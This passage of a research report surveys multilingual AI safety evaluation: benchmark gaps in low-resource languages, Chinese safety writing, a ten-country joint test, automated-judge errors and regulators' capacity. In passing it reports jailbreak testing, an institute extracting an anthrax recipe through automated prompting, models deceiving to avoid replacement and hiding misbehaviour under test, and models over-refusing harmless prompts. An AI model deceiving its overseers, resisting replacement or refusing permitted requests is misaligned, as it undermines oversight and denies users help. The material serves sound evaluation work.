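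*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 multilingual benchmarks, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general abilities such as reasoning. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks concentrate on low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text for training or testing models, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect good test material in these languages, but they have mostly used it to test abilities. BharatBench, a set of ability tests, was developed with its own linguists for 22 Indian languages, and no safety benchmark for those languages has been attempted on that scale.

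Native speakers wrote all the material in only 8 of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others mix original writing with translated or machine-generated text. Mustafa and Wu found the most native-written material for Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, where particular institutions had invested in it. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa remain largely absent. An Andean authority that wanted a safety test in Quechua would therefore probably have to commission one.

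Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, also found that many African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other regions. They narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 relevant studies. A third review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), likewise lists dataset availability among the field's problems.

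Coverage is growing. Lemofouet and colleagues list recent benchmarks for South-East Asia and Singapore, and one that covers 14 languages and takes its test categories from regional regulations. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani have added RefusEU, a dataset for training models to refuse dangerous requests, with over 4,000 examples in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote the examples from instructions translated from Polish, so the dataset contains little that is specific to each country.

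This evidence does not show that the gap has narrowed. The three reviews selected studies because they were multilingual or went beyond English, so they cannot be used to measure English's share of the whole field. English-language safety research has grown very quickly since 2024. More languages now have some safety tests, but the English lead that Yong and colleagues measured may well have increased.

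### Why researchers write in English

Nearly all of the work described so far, including the research on Bengali and Hausa, is written in English. Lemofouet and colleagues, several of whom work in Cameroon and Nigeria, wrote their review of low-resource languages in English too.

The field's main conferences publish in English, and researchers need to publish there for their careers. The leading American and British developers also write their safety reports in English. English is also the language of LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss ideas and early results. A researcher in Lima who writes in Spanish can reach local officials more easily, but most of the people who might cite, fund or hire them won't read the work.

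Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without formal review, have recently strengthened the incentive. Until February 2026, arXiv, the largest in computer science, accepted papers in any language as long as the abstract was also in English. It now requires a full English version, although authors may still include the original. The translation-industry publication Slator reports that arXiv's volunteer moderators cannot read every language, and that arXiv also presented the change as a way to help papers reach more readers.

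Authors may use AI for the translation. According to Slashdot's summary of a *Nature* article, Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told them to check the result because arXiv has found AI translation "good but not good enough".

The rule directly affects few papers. About 1% of submissions were in other languages, or a couple of hundred of the more than 20,000 that arrive each month. A few papers in other languages have mattered a great deal, though. Physics Today mentions a 2005 paper in French on algebraic geometry that has 1,212 citations.

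SSRN, a server popular with legal scholars and social scientists, has gone further. Since 1 December 2025 it has refused papers not written in English, even those with an English title and abstract (*Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, 2026). It attributes the change to a rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. The change probably matters more for AI policy than arXiv's does, because law is national and there is good reason to write a commentary on Peru's AI rules in Spanish.

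These rules should lower the outward barrier a little for papers that authors translate. If the Cusco researcher posts a Spanish paper on arXiv, a developer in California will now find a complete English version beside it. But the author has to supply the translation, and a careless machine translation could garble the prompts that made the model fail. The inward barrier is unchanged, because neither server requires authors who write in English to provide a Spanish or Vietnamese version.

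### The Chinese literature

China has the largest body of AI research outside the English-speaking countries, and Chinese scientists publish much of it in English. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the five organisations with the most AI articles from 2017 to 2022 are all Chinese, even though the count excludes work published only in Chinese.

However, ETO requires only an English title or abstract, and some Chinese articles have an English abstract but a text entirely in Chinese. One is *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Yao and Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai. If a database includes the article, it can enter an English-based count, although a specialist who doesn't read Chinese could read only the abstract. So ETO's figure for China, although a minimum, can overstate how much of the research outsiders can use.

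Yao and Zhang's abstract also covers more under existential risk than an English-speaking researcher would probably expect. They mention human extinction as a possible final outcome, and say that existential risk depends on reaching human-level or superhuman AI, which still faces obstacles. But under the same heading, they also discuss problems with algorithms and employment that have already appeared.

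Universities and state research institutes write much of the Chinese-language material, and a good part of it is about policy. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to advancing global AI safety governance, and its strategic practice"), Liu and Xu (2025) apply China's official ideas about international security to AI. Their article appeared in the social science journal of Southwest Petroleum University, where few foreign AI specialists would look. Even a search in Chinese would need care, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

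Some of the writing is for the general public. In Peng and Zeng's interview *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"), Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, calls failed alignment and loss of control the central risks. He describes experiments in which models used deception to avoid being replaced, and others in which they hid misbehaviour when they recognised that they were being tested. English-speaking safety researchers would find these concerns familiar, but they might not know that Chinese newspaper readers were also hearing about them.

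Chinese specialists seem to follow the international literature closely. In *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An analysis of the global governance of AI"), Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) mapped research on AI governance for a Chinese audience using 920 papers from Web of Science, an international database that is mostly in English. Several of them work for the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds much of the country's research. Their article gives Chinese officials a guide to work published mostly abroad, but English-speaking officials who consulted the same database would see little of what Chinese scholars write for each other.

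None of these sources measures how much safety research exists only in Chinese. The examples are mostly policy and commentary, possibly because technical researchers in China write mainly for English-language conferences. If this is typical, foreign readers miss more about what Chinese officials and their advisers think safety tests are for than about how Chinese researchers run them.

### Who translates

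Some institutions translate their own work. Fudan University published the report *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with an English edition, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026). Institutions choose what to translate with foreign readers in mind, so their English publications may not be typical of what they publish for readers at home.

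Newsletters and bloggers use different criteria to choose what to translate. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a personal essay that spread widely in China. Liu predicted that AI would soon match his own programming, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic and OpenAI to share the most advanced systems. Five days later, Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted long passages of it in English. A careful Chinese paper on the reliability of automated tests would be much less likely to attract a translator than a dramatic personal essay that was already famous.

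Translation can also bring a text back into its original language. On 8 September 2026 the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the report, and on 11 September Cowhig translated the *Global Times* story into English in the blog post *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. A hurried reader could have mistaken the translation for evidence of Chinese opinion, although most of it relayed an American warning.

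Many people in the AI industry rely on a small number of such go-betweens. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) describes meeting people who say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend an AI strategy that depends on what China will do. He spent two weeks interviewing a dozen specialists on China and AI, and read the original documents they sent him. This is a sensible method, but it limits his readers to the documents those specialists thought important.

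Tsinghua University in Beijing published a complete Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in the American journal *Science*. Several senior Tsinghua professors co-wrote the article. Even they published in English to reach an international audience, with a translation for readers in China.

### How a warning in *Qiushi* reached English readers

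On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

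The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a passage on forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then calls for firm limits and for AI to remain under human control, but also for room for industry to experiment. Because the major powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends that they start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health.

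By 21 November English-speaking safety researchers could read about the essay on LessWrong. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relayed the view of Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post also cautioned that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down.

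It also pointed out that one term is hard to translate. Qing Yuan places the danger in a period of *zhineng baofa*, which can mean "intelligence explosion", the English term for AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of progress. A Party journal has endorsed a specific and disputed scenario only if the first reading is right, but the warning about human survival is the same either way.

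On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026) ("What practical challenges does the global governance of AI face?"). It kept the warning and linked to the full essay, but left out the proposals. A translation of only the short version would give English readers a gloomier impression than Qing Yuan's original does.

Readers who had followed the Chinese discussion would have been less surprised. Yao and Zhang had written about human extinction two years before. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers had described. The *Qiushi* essay was new mainly because of where it appeared.

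The essay also makes two points that are more immediately useful to a regulator in a poorer country. Qing Yuan argues that many developing countries lack the computing power and local-language datasets to build large models, and so have to adapt to rules that others write. The essay also mentions flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and attributes the delayed response to incompatible reporting rules, but gives no details of these incidents. The summary at the top of the LessWrong post concentrates on human survival, so an official who read only that would miss both points.

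Five days is quick, but this was a short text in a famous journal on a subject that English-speaking researchers already cared about. A technical finding in a provincial university's journal has none of those advantages. English readers also can't easily tell how many important texts never reach them, because they hear only about the ones that do.

### Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish and Portuguese

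The available figures for these languages cover what researchers study. Röttger and colleagues found one safety dataset solely in Korean and one solely in French, but none solely in Japanese, Spanish or Portuguese. Mustafa and Wu's collection includes one benchmark for Portuguese and another for Spanish and related languages, but both test abilities, not safety. RefusEU has since added safety material in French, Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish and Portuguese have hundreds of millions of speakers, so a shortage of speakers or digital text cannot explain why they have so few safety tests.

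How much safety research people write in these languages is a separate question. ETO's count misses reports published only in Chinese, and it would also miss any published only in Japanese or Portuguese. People at least have a strong reason to translate Chinese texts, because American companies and officials want to know what their main rival is planning. A Spanish-language report from a Bolivian university on dangerous medical advice in Quechua would probably go untranslated for much longer.

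## Do safety tests made in English hold in other languages?

Safety tests made in English hold only in part in other languages. Models that behave well in English usually behave fairly well in other major languages, but safeguards can be weaker outside English, and an English score does not show where or by how much. Tests in other languages can also be unreliable, because translation can change a question's meaning. Researchers often use a language model to grade the answers, and these automated judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

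### A joint test in ten languages

Government institutes in an international network have tried sharing the work of multilingual testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that ran up to February 2025. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The main purpose was to improve testing methods, and the scores were secondary.

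The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language also graded the answers, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two disagreed.

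Across the languages, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model is which. Results in other languages were mostly within 10 to 15% of those in English. Japanese and Mandarin lagged, as did Kiswahili, so a shortage of digital text cannot fully explain the gap. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest in every language, and protection of intellectual property was strongest in most.

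Both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, with a share of acceptable answers about 8% lower for one and about 14% lower for the other. A regulator who assumed that models always perform best in English would have missed this.

Some answers passed only because the model didn't understand the prompt. The French team found cases of this, and some of the Telugu answers were too garbled to do any obvious harm. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Telugu answers, thought the safest reply to most of these prompts would have been to admit not understanding the language, but the models rarely did this.

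Many replies were also in the wrong language. One model answered more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. One answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and most of the rest in Mandarin. A Telugu score based largely on English replies is weak evidence of how safe the model's Telugu replies are.

Answers that pass the same test can also differ in quality. When a prompt concerned denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said only that girls could benefit from schooling. Both were acceptable under the grading rules.

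The exercise is better evidence of what goes wrong in multilingual testing than of how safe today's products are. Both models tested are now old, and apart from a few checks in English, Japanese and Mandarin, the results come from a single run per language. There were few annotators, with only one each for Farsi and Telugu. The Cantonese and Farsi sets left out the jailbreaking prompts, which were the hardest, so the overall scores for those two languages can't be compared with the others.

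### When the automated judge is wrong

The judge and the human graders disagreed in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. The rate was between 6 and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages, including English. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, because the judge often treated the warning as sufficient.

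The effect of such errors depends on whether the judge marks unsafe answers as safe or safe answers as unsafe. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are unsafe, a true rate of 20%, and the judge mislabels 150 of the 1,000, the same rate of disagreement as in Telugu.

| How the 150 errors fall | Answers reported as unsafe | Reported unsafe rate | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass unsafe answers (worst case) | 50 | 5% | 150 |
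| Half pass unsafe answers, half flag safe ones | 200 | 20% | 75 |
| All flag safe answers | 350 | 35% | 0 |

In the worst case, the model looks four times safer than it is. If the errors are evenly split, with the judge missing 75 unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 75 safe ones, they cancel out and the reported rate is exactly right.

In the Japanese team's published results, the judge's only errors were passing answers that people had found unacceptable. On 400 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime, people found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of them. For the other model, it passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. The judge's verdicts alone would have put the first model's unsafe rate at 10% instead of 20%, and the second's at about 3% instead of 7.5%. The team considers the judge promising as a screening tool. That is true of the answers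 it flags, but somebody would still have to read the rest, since it let through about half or more of the unacceptable ones.

In Kiswahili, the judge made errors in both directions. It flagged some harmless answers as unsafe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't". A correction based on the Japanese results would therefore not work for Kiswahili.

In French, people and the judge agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time, but on two of the three datasets they disagreed on whether it was a refusal in 8% of cases. The published disagreement rate for French is 8.3%, so the published rates seem to include disagreements about refusals, not just about harm. The 15.0% rate for Telugu does not mean that the judge missed harmful content in 15% of answers.

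Human grading is also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. In the Japanese part of the exercise, the graders could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

More specific grading questions seem to help. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the American data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, used up to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt about what a harmful answer would contain. Two people who graded the same answers this way agreed on 94% of the items. The paper also compared panels of three automated judges using F1, a score that combines how much harmful content a judge catches with how often the content it flags is harmful, where 1 is perfect. The panel that did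 best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them, but 0.75 on prompts that translators had put into Korean and adapted to Korea. A panel that included a Korean-made model scored slightly lower on the original English but held up better across all versions.

Evaluators therefore have to check a judge in each language, and many studies don't. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds examples in published work of researchers grading Arabic answers with a judge that others had validated only in English. Other studies report one figure for agreement between judges and people across all their languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tests whether models will write misinformation, reports agreement for each language. Its three judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement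 was notably lower and less consistent in Igbo.

Adding a second LLM judge may not settle whether a response is safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges are reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagree with each other about what is safe. They agree most on visible features, such as whether the model refused, and particularly poorly on cultural sensitivity, where a foreign evaluator would most want a second opinion.

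### What 12.8% agreement means

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about caste, religion, gender, health, politics and other subjects, a quarter of them harmless, and native speakers translated them. Each model answered all 6,000 translated prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Agreement across languages was only 12.8%.

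A prompt counted as agreement only if a model's answers received the same label in every language, and "safe" and "refusal" were separate labels. A model that declined in Hindi and gave a harmless explanation in Tamil was therefore counted as inconsistent, even though neither answer would hurt anyone. So the 87% figure does not mean that the models were safe in one language and dangerous in another that often.

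The judge's own mistakes also add up across 12 languages. If it mislabelled one answer in ten at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels for only about 28% of prompts. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 overall, ranging from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The human graders agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.67.

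In the same study, 63.3% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in English also did so in a majority of cases across the other languages. The paper gives each model a consistency score, from 58% to 85%. These scores must use a looser measure than the one behind the 12.8% average, since all ten models scored at least 58%.

GPT-4o, the judge, labelled about 1% of Grok-3's answers unsafe, and nearly half of those from Qwen1.5-7B, a small and older model. The judge was also told to count factual errors as unsafe, so a model with poor Odia could be rated unsafe for its mistakes alone. In an audit of 400 answers, people found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 safe ones that it had labelled unsafe. If that sample is typical, the reported unsafe rates are about 4.5 percentage points too low on average.

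Models can also be too cautious. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested four open-weight models in English and five other languages, and found that safety training made answers to harmless questions less useful, usually more so outside English. In many cases, the languages with greater losses also had weaker protection. Safety training could therefore give a Quechua speaker a worse answer to an innocent question about medicines without protecting them any better from dangerous answers. Tests that count only harmful answers would not detect this loss of usefulness.

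### Translating a test or adapting it

A literal translation can alter a test without anyone noticing. In the joint exercise, one English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". The request sounded much more innocent in Malay, so the model was answering a different question in each language. Some of the Telugu prompts had been translated twice, from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistake in the English carried over.

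Translations made with the same care can differ in quality between languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a project that translated material into Hausa and Swahili using identical methods and checks. The Swahili comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, but the Hausa policy material fell below it. For Bengali, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) cites a 71% error rate when language models did the translating.

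Even a perfectly translated test prompt can be invalid where the law is different. For the Cantonese test, Canada's team used the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death, so the request was legal there. The prompt was therefore invalid, because grading it as intended would have penalised a model for a lawful answer.

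Translated tests also keep the original's list of dangers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and instead lists 25 types of harm for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. Even countries that share a language can need different lists. IndicSafe's Bengali prompts reflect life in India, and *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* points out that they omit problems specific to Bangladesh, such as fraud through the mobile payment service bKash and food adulterated with formalin.

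The effect can be large, as tests in Taiwanese Mandarin show. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters, which are separate programs that screen users' messages, not chatbots themselves. The test used 400 messages, half of them harmful and half harmless but on similar subjects. For example, one harmful message imitates a notice from the shopping site Shopee, and its harmless counterpart resembles a real notice. On scams, IBM's general-purpose filter had an F1 score of 0.18, compared with 0.93 for a filter trained on Taiwanese material.

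Hsu and colleagues built the local filter and trained it on the same six types of harm as the test, which gives it an advantage. The test also has only about 33 harmful messages of each type, so the scores are rough. But the pattern is plausible. IBM's filter got a perfect score on political manipulation and did better on tests in English. It failed mainly on scams and illegal investment offers, which are hard to detect without knowing local companies and habits. By the same reasoning, a Spanish test written in Madrid could miss frauds that are common in La Paz.

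Adapting a test to each country makes scores hard to compare, because the questions differ. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for Korea. They took 670 prompts that mentioned American places or institutions and produced four versions of each, one for every combination of language (English or Korean) and references (American or Korean). Professional translators adapted the prompts without AI. Changing the language affected the average score about two and a half times as much as changing the country references. This method lets an evaluator separate the two effects, but it needs skilled people and still starts from dangers identified for the United States.

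Culturally adapted prompts are best used alongside translated ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English, translated and culturally adapted prompts, and found that the adapted prompts revealed failures that the translated ones missed. The paper recommends adapted prompts for wider coverage and does not present them as a harder test. It also found that results in English did not predict results in other languages.

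### Is the gap closing?

Newer models show a smaller difference between languages, and sometimes none. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A model scored 1 for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for complying. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in all four languages, but only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. The test did not measure how many harmless messages those filters would also block.

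The other 12 models scored on average about 0.04 lower in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese than in English. The gap shrinks to 0.03 when English is compared with the average for all four languages, because a quarter of those prompts were in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, about 0.16, while three models did slightly better outside English. These findings are limited because all three languages have plenty of digital text, and because language models did both the translating and the grading.

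Lee and colleagues found the reverse of the usual pattern. On prompts without local references, 12 of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave less harmful content in Korean than in English. The average difference was about 10 points out of 100. The test itself probably explains part of this, because specialists had refined the prompts against mostly American models, and translation may have made them less effective. With simple, direct requests, the overall difference almost disappeared. The commercial closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often, by 6 points.

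The models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, up to about twice as many as in English. General caution therefore explains some of the apparent safety, but not all of it, since most models also gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues note that the study attributes part of this reversal to weaker models' limited abilities. A model that barely understands a language can't give much dangerous help in it, so lower vulnerability in that language isn't always a sign of good safety training.

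Small open-weight models still show the older pattern. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Translation and grading were both automated, so some of the 35 may be translation or grading errors. The paper describes this as the gap that remains after two more years of multilingual safety training, but it compares its results with a 2023 study of GPT-4, a much larger model.

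The gap seems to have become small for the leading commercial models in languages with a lot of digital text. That is less reassuring for a country where people mostly use free open-weight models, or where they speak a language that nobody has tested. None of these studies included Quechua, and the evidence on low-resource languages is too mixed to predict the results of a test in it.

### What an average can hide

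A model's average rate of unsafe answers across languages can be low even when its rate in one language is very high. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time in nine languages and 30% of the time in Quechua. The average is 4.8%, so the developer could truthfully state that fewer than 5% of answers were unsafe. If the developer weighted the languages by number of users, the Quechua result would barely affect the average.

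Averages across subjects can also hide differences between languages. In the joint exercise, both models' overall results in French were within about 1% of English, but they did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The gap was larger in Japan's own run, where one model failed 63.7% of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese and 26.3% in English. That 37-point difference is far larger than the 10 to 15% for the exercise as a whole. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* also found weaknesses confined to a particular subject in a particular language, which the overall scores did not reveal.

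Readers can therefore learn very little from a model card's claim that the developer "evaluated" a model in some number of languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* warns that readers will reasonably assume these tests were about as rigorous as the English ones. It proposes auditing each language's part of a dataset separately, including who wrote and graded it and how much the graders agreed.

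Separate results for every language and subject require many more prompts. Naphade's test has 670 prompts in each language, but they cover 335 kinds of risk, so each risk has only two prompts in Japanese. Two prompts can contribute to an average, but they are far too few to show whether a model handles that risk safely.

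## What can regulators and evaluators outside the main centres check for themselves?

An authority with an account, some money and fluent speakers can check how a released model answers questions in its country's languages. Very few governments can test a leading closed model before its release, and most of them need the developer's consent to do so. Almost every authority has to take the developer's word for how it trained the model and what the model did inside the company.

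A government body's staff, legal powers and access to models determine what it can check, and few bodies have all three. Britain has specialists and early access to models but cannot compel a company to do anything, while the European Union has strong legal powers but fewer specialists.

### Britain's institute as a yardstick

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a total workforce of about 100 and £360 million in government funding. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far higher pay from AI companies.

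The money pays for tests that a small authority could not easily copy. In a test observed by The New York Times, four specialists tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused when they asked in various ways. They then used a purpose-built algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In another test, the institute measured how quickly models could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

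According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of these weaknesses. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. An authority in Lima could use Inspect to test models in Quechua, but it would have to write the questions itself.

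The New York Times reports that even this institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, and that the institute shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A foreign regulator that relied on the institute's tests would therefore get expert evidence about particular dangers, but no guarantee that a model was safe.

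The British government also has commercial ties with the companies whose models its institute tests. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new government laboratory on biological threats. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but a government that depends on a company's help may be slower to confront it over other matters.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive only about $10 million this year. This is not directly comparable to the British £360 million, which is not a one-year budget. The American body also has an advantage that funding can't provide, because most of the leading closed-model developers are subject to US law.

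### The European Union has powers and is still hiring

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Articles 91 to 93 of the act allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that companies would then have to answer requests for information and, "where necessary", give access to their models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*.

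Virkkunen was replying to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce these rules. At the time, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* later reported that the two units most involved in enforcement had 71 people. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other handles risk management for the most advanced models, including risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The first unit presumably employs many lawyers, so the figure of 71 isn't comparable to Britain's 100 technical specialists.

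The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. That would bring the total to about 111, but the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office has already fallen short of one hiring plan. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which appears to date from 2025, reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. Months after that deadline, Virkkunen gave a figure of 140.

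The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which supports national authorities too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the panel and names Alessandro Abate of Oxford as Lead Scientific Adviser. Even a regulator as large as the Commission recruits from the same small group of specialists. One of the first people in the AI Office's safety unit came from the British institute.

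The AI Office's powers matter most when a company does not want to cooperate. Britain's institute has to stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model. The AI Office doesn't need the developer's goodwill in the same way, but its powers are of little use without staff who can work out what to inspect and tell whether the developer's answer is complete.

### Institutes elsewhere

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia were among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since then, and The New York Times lists India among the countries with one. An institute can be anything from a large laboratory to a few officials with a website, so having one is weak evidence of what a country can check, and published tests are better evidence.

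| Country | Government's main working languages | Published testing work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | English | Jointly led the ten-language test of two models |
| Japan | Japanese | Jointly led the same test; measured how often an automated judge passed unacceptable Japanese answers |
| South Korea | Korean | Took part; also helped build a test of 14 models that separates the effects of language and local references |
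| Canada | English, French | Took part; reviewed the answers in Cantonese and Telugu |
| Kenya | English, Swahili | Took part in the test, which included Kiswahili |
| India | Hindi, English | Has an institute; was not among the participants |
| Brazil | Portuguese | Has an institute; was not among the participants |
| China | Chinese | Has an institute; was not among the participants |

Japan and South Korea have shown that they can do careful independent work in their own languages. Kenya has shown that a country with less money can contribute to a demanding test, but because the participants shared prompts and methods, this isn't evidence that Kenya could run one alone.

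Brazil and India may have run other tests, so their absence from this exercise is only weak evidence about their abilities. China is in a different position because its developers make many of the best open-weight models, so its officials can question those companies under their own laws and in their own language. A Brazilian official would have to question the same companies, or American ones, across a border.

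The joint exercise used two open-weight models, so no institute needed a developer's permission to take part. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the results about the participants' skill in writing, translating and grading tests, but nothing about whether a company would let them examine an unreleased model.

A government can also take part in international testing without having many specialists of its own. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside organisations that supplied expertise for the exercise, including the national science agency's data research group, a university institute and a computer security company. Australia did not open its own AI security centre until 2026, more than a year later. Peru or Mozambique could do the same if their universities had people with the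 right skills. An official there might find good linguists and doctors more easily than engineers who have tested large models.

### Who sees a model before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Britain's institute, the only one outside the United States with early access, published findings six days after the announcement. The institute also has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind for access to their models before release.

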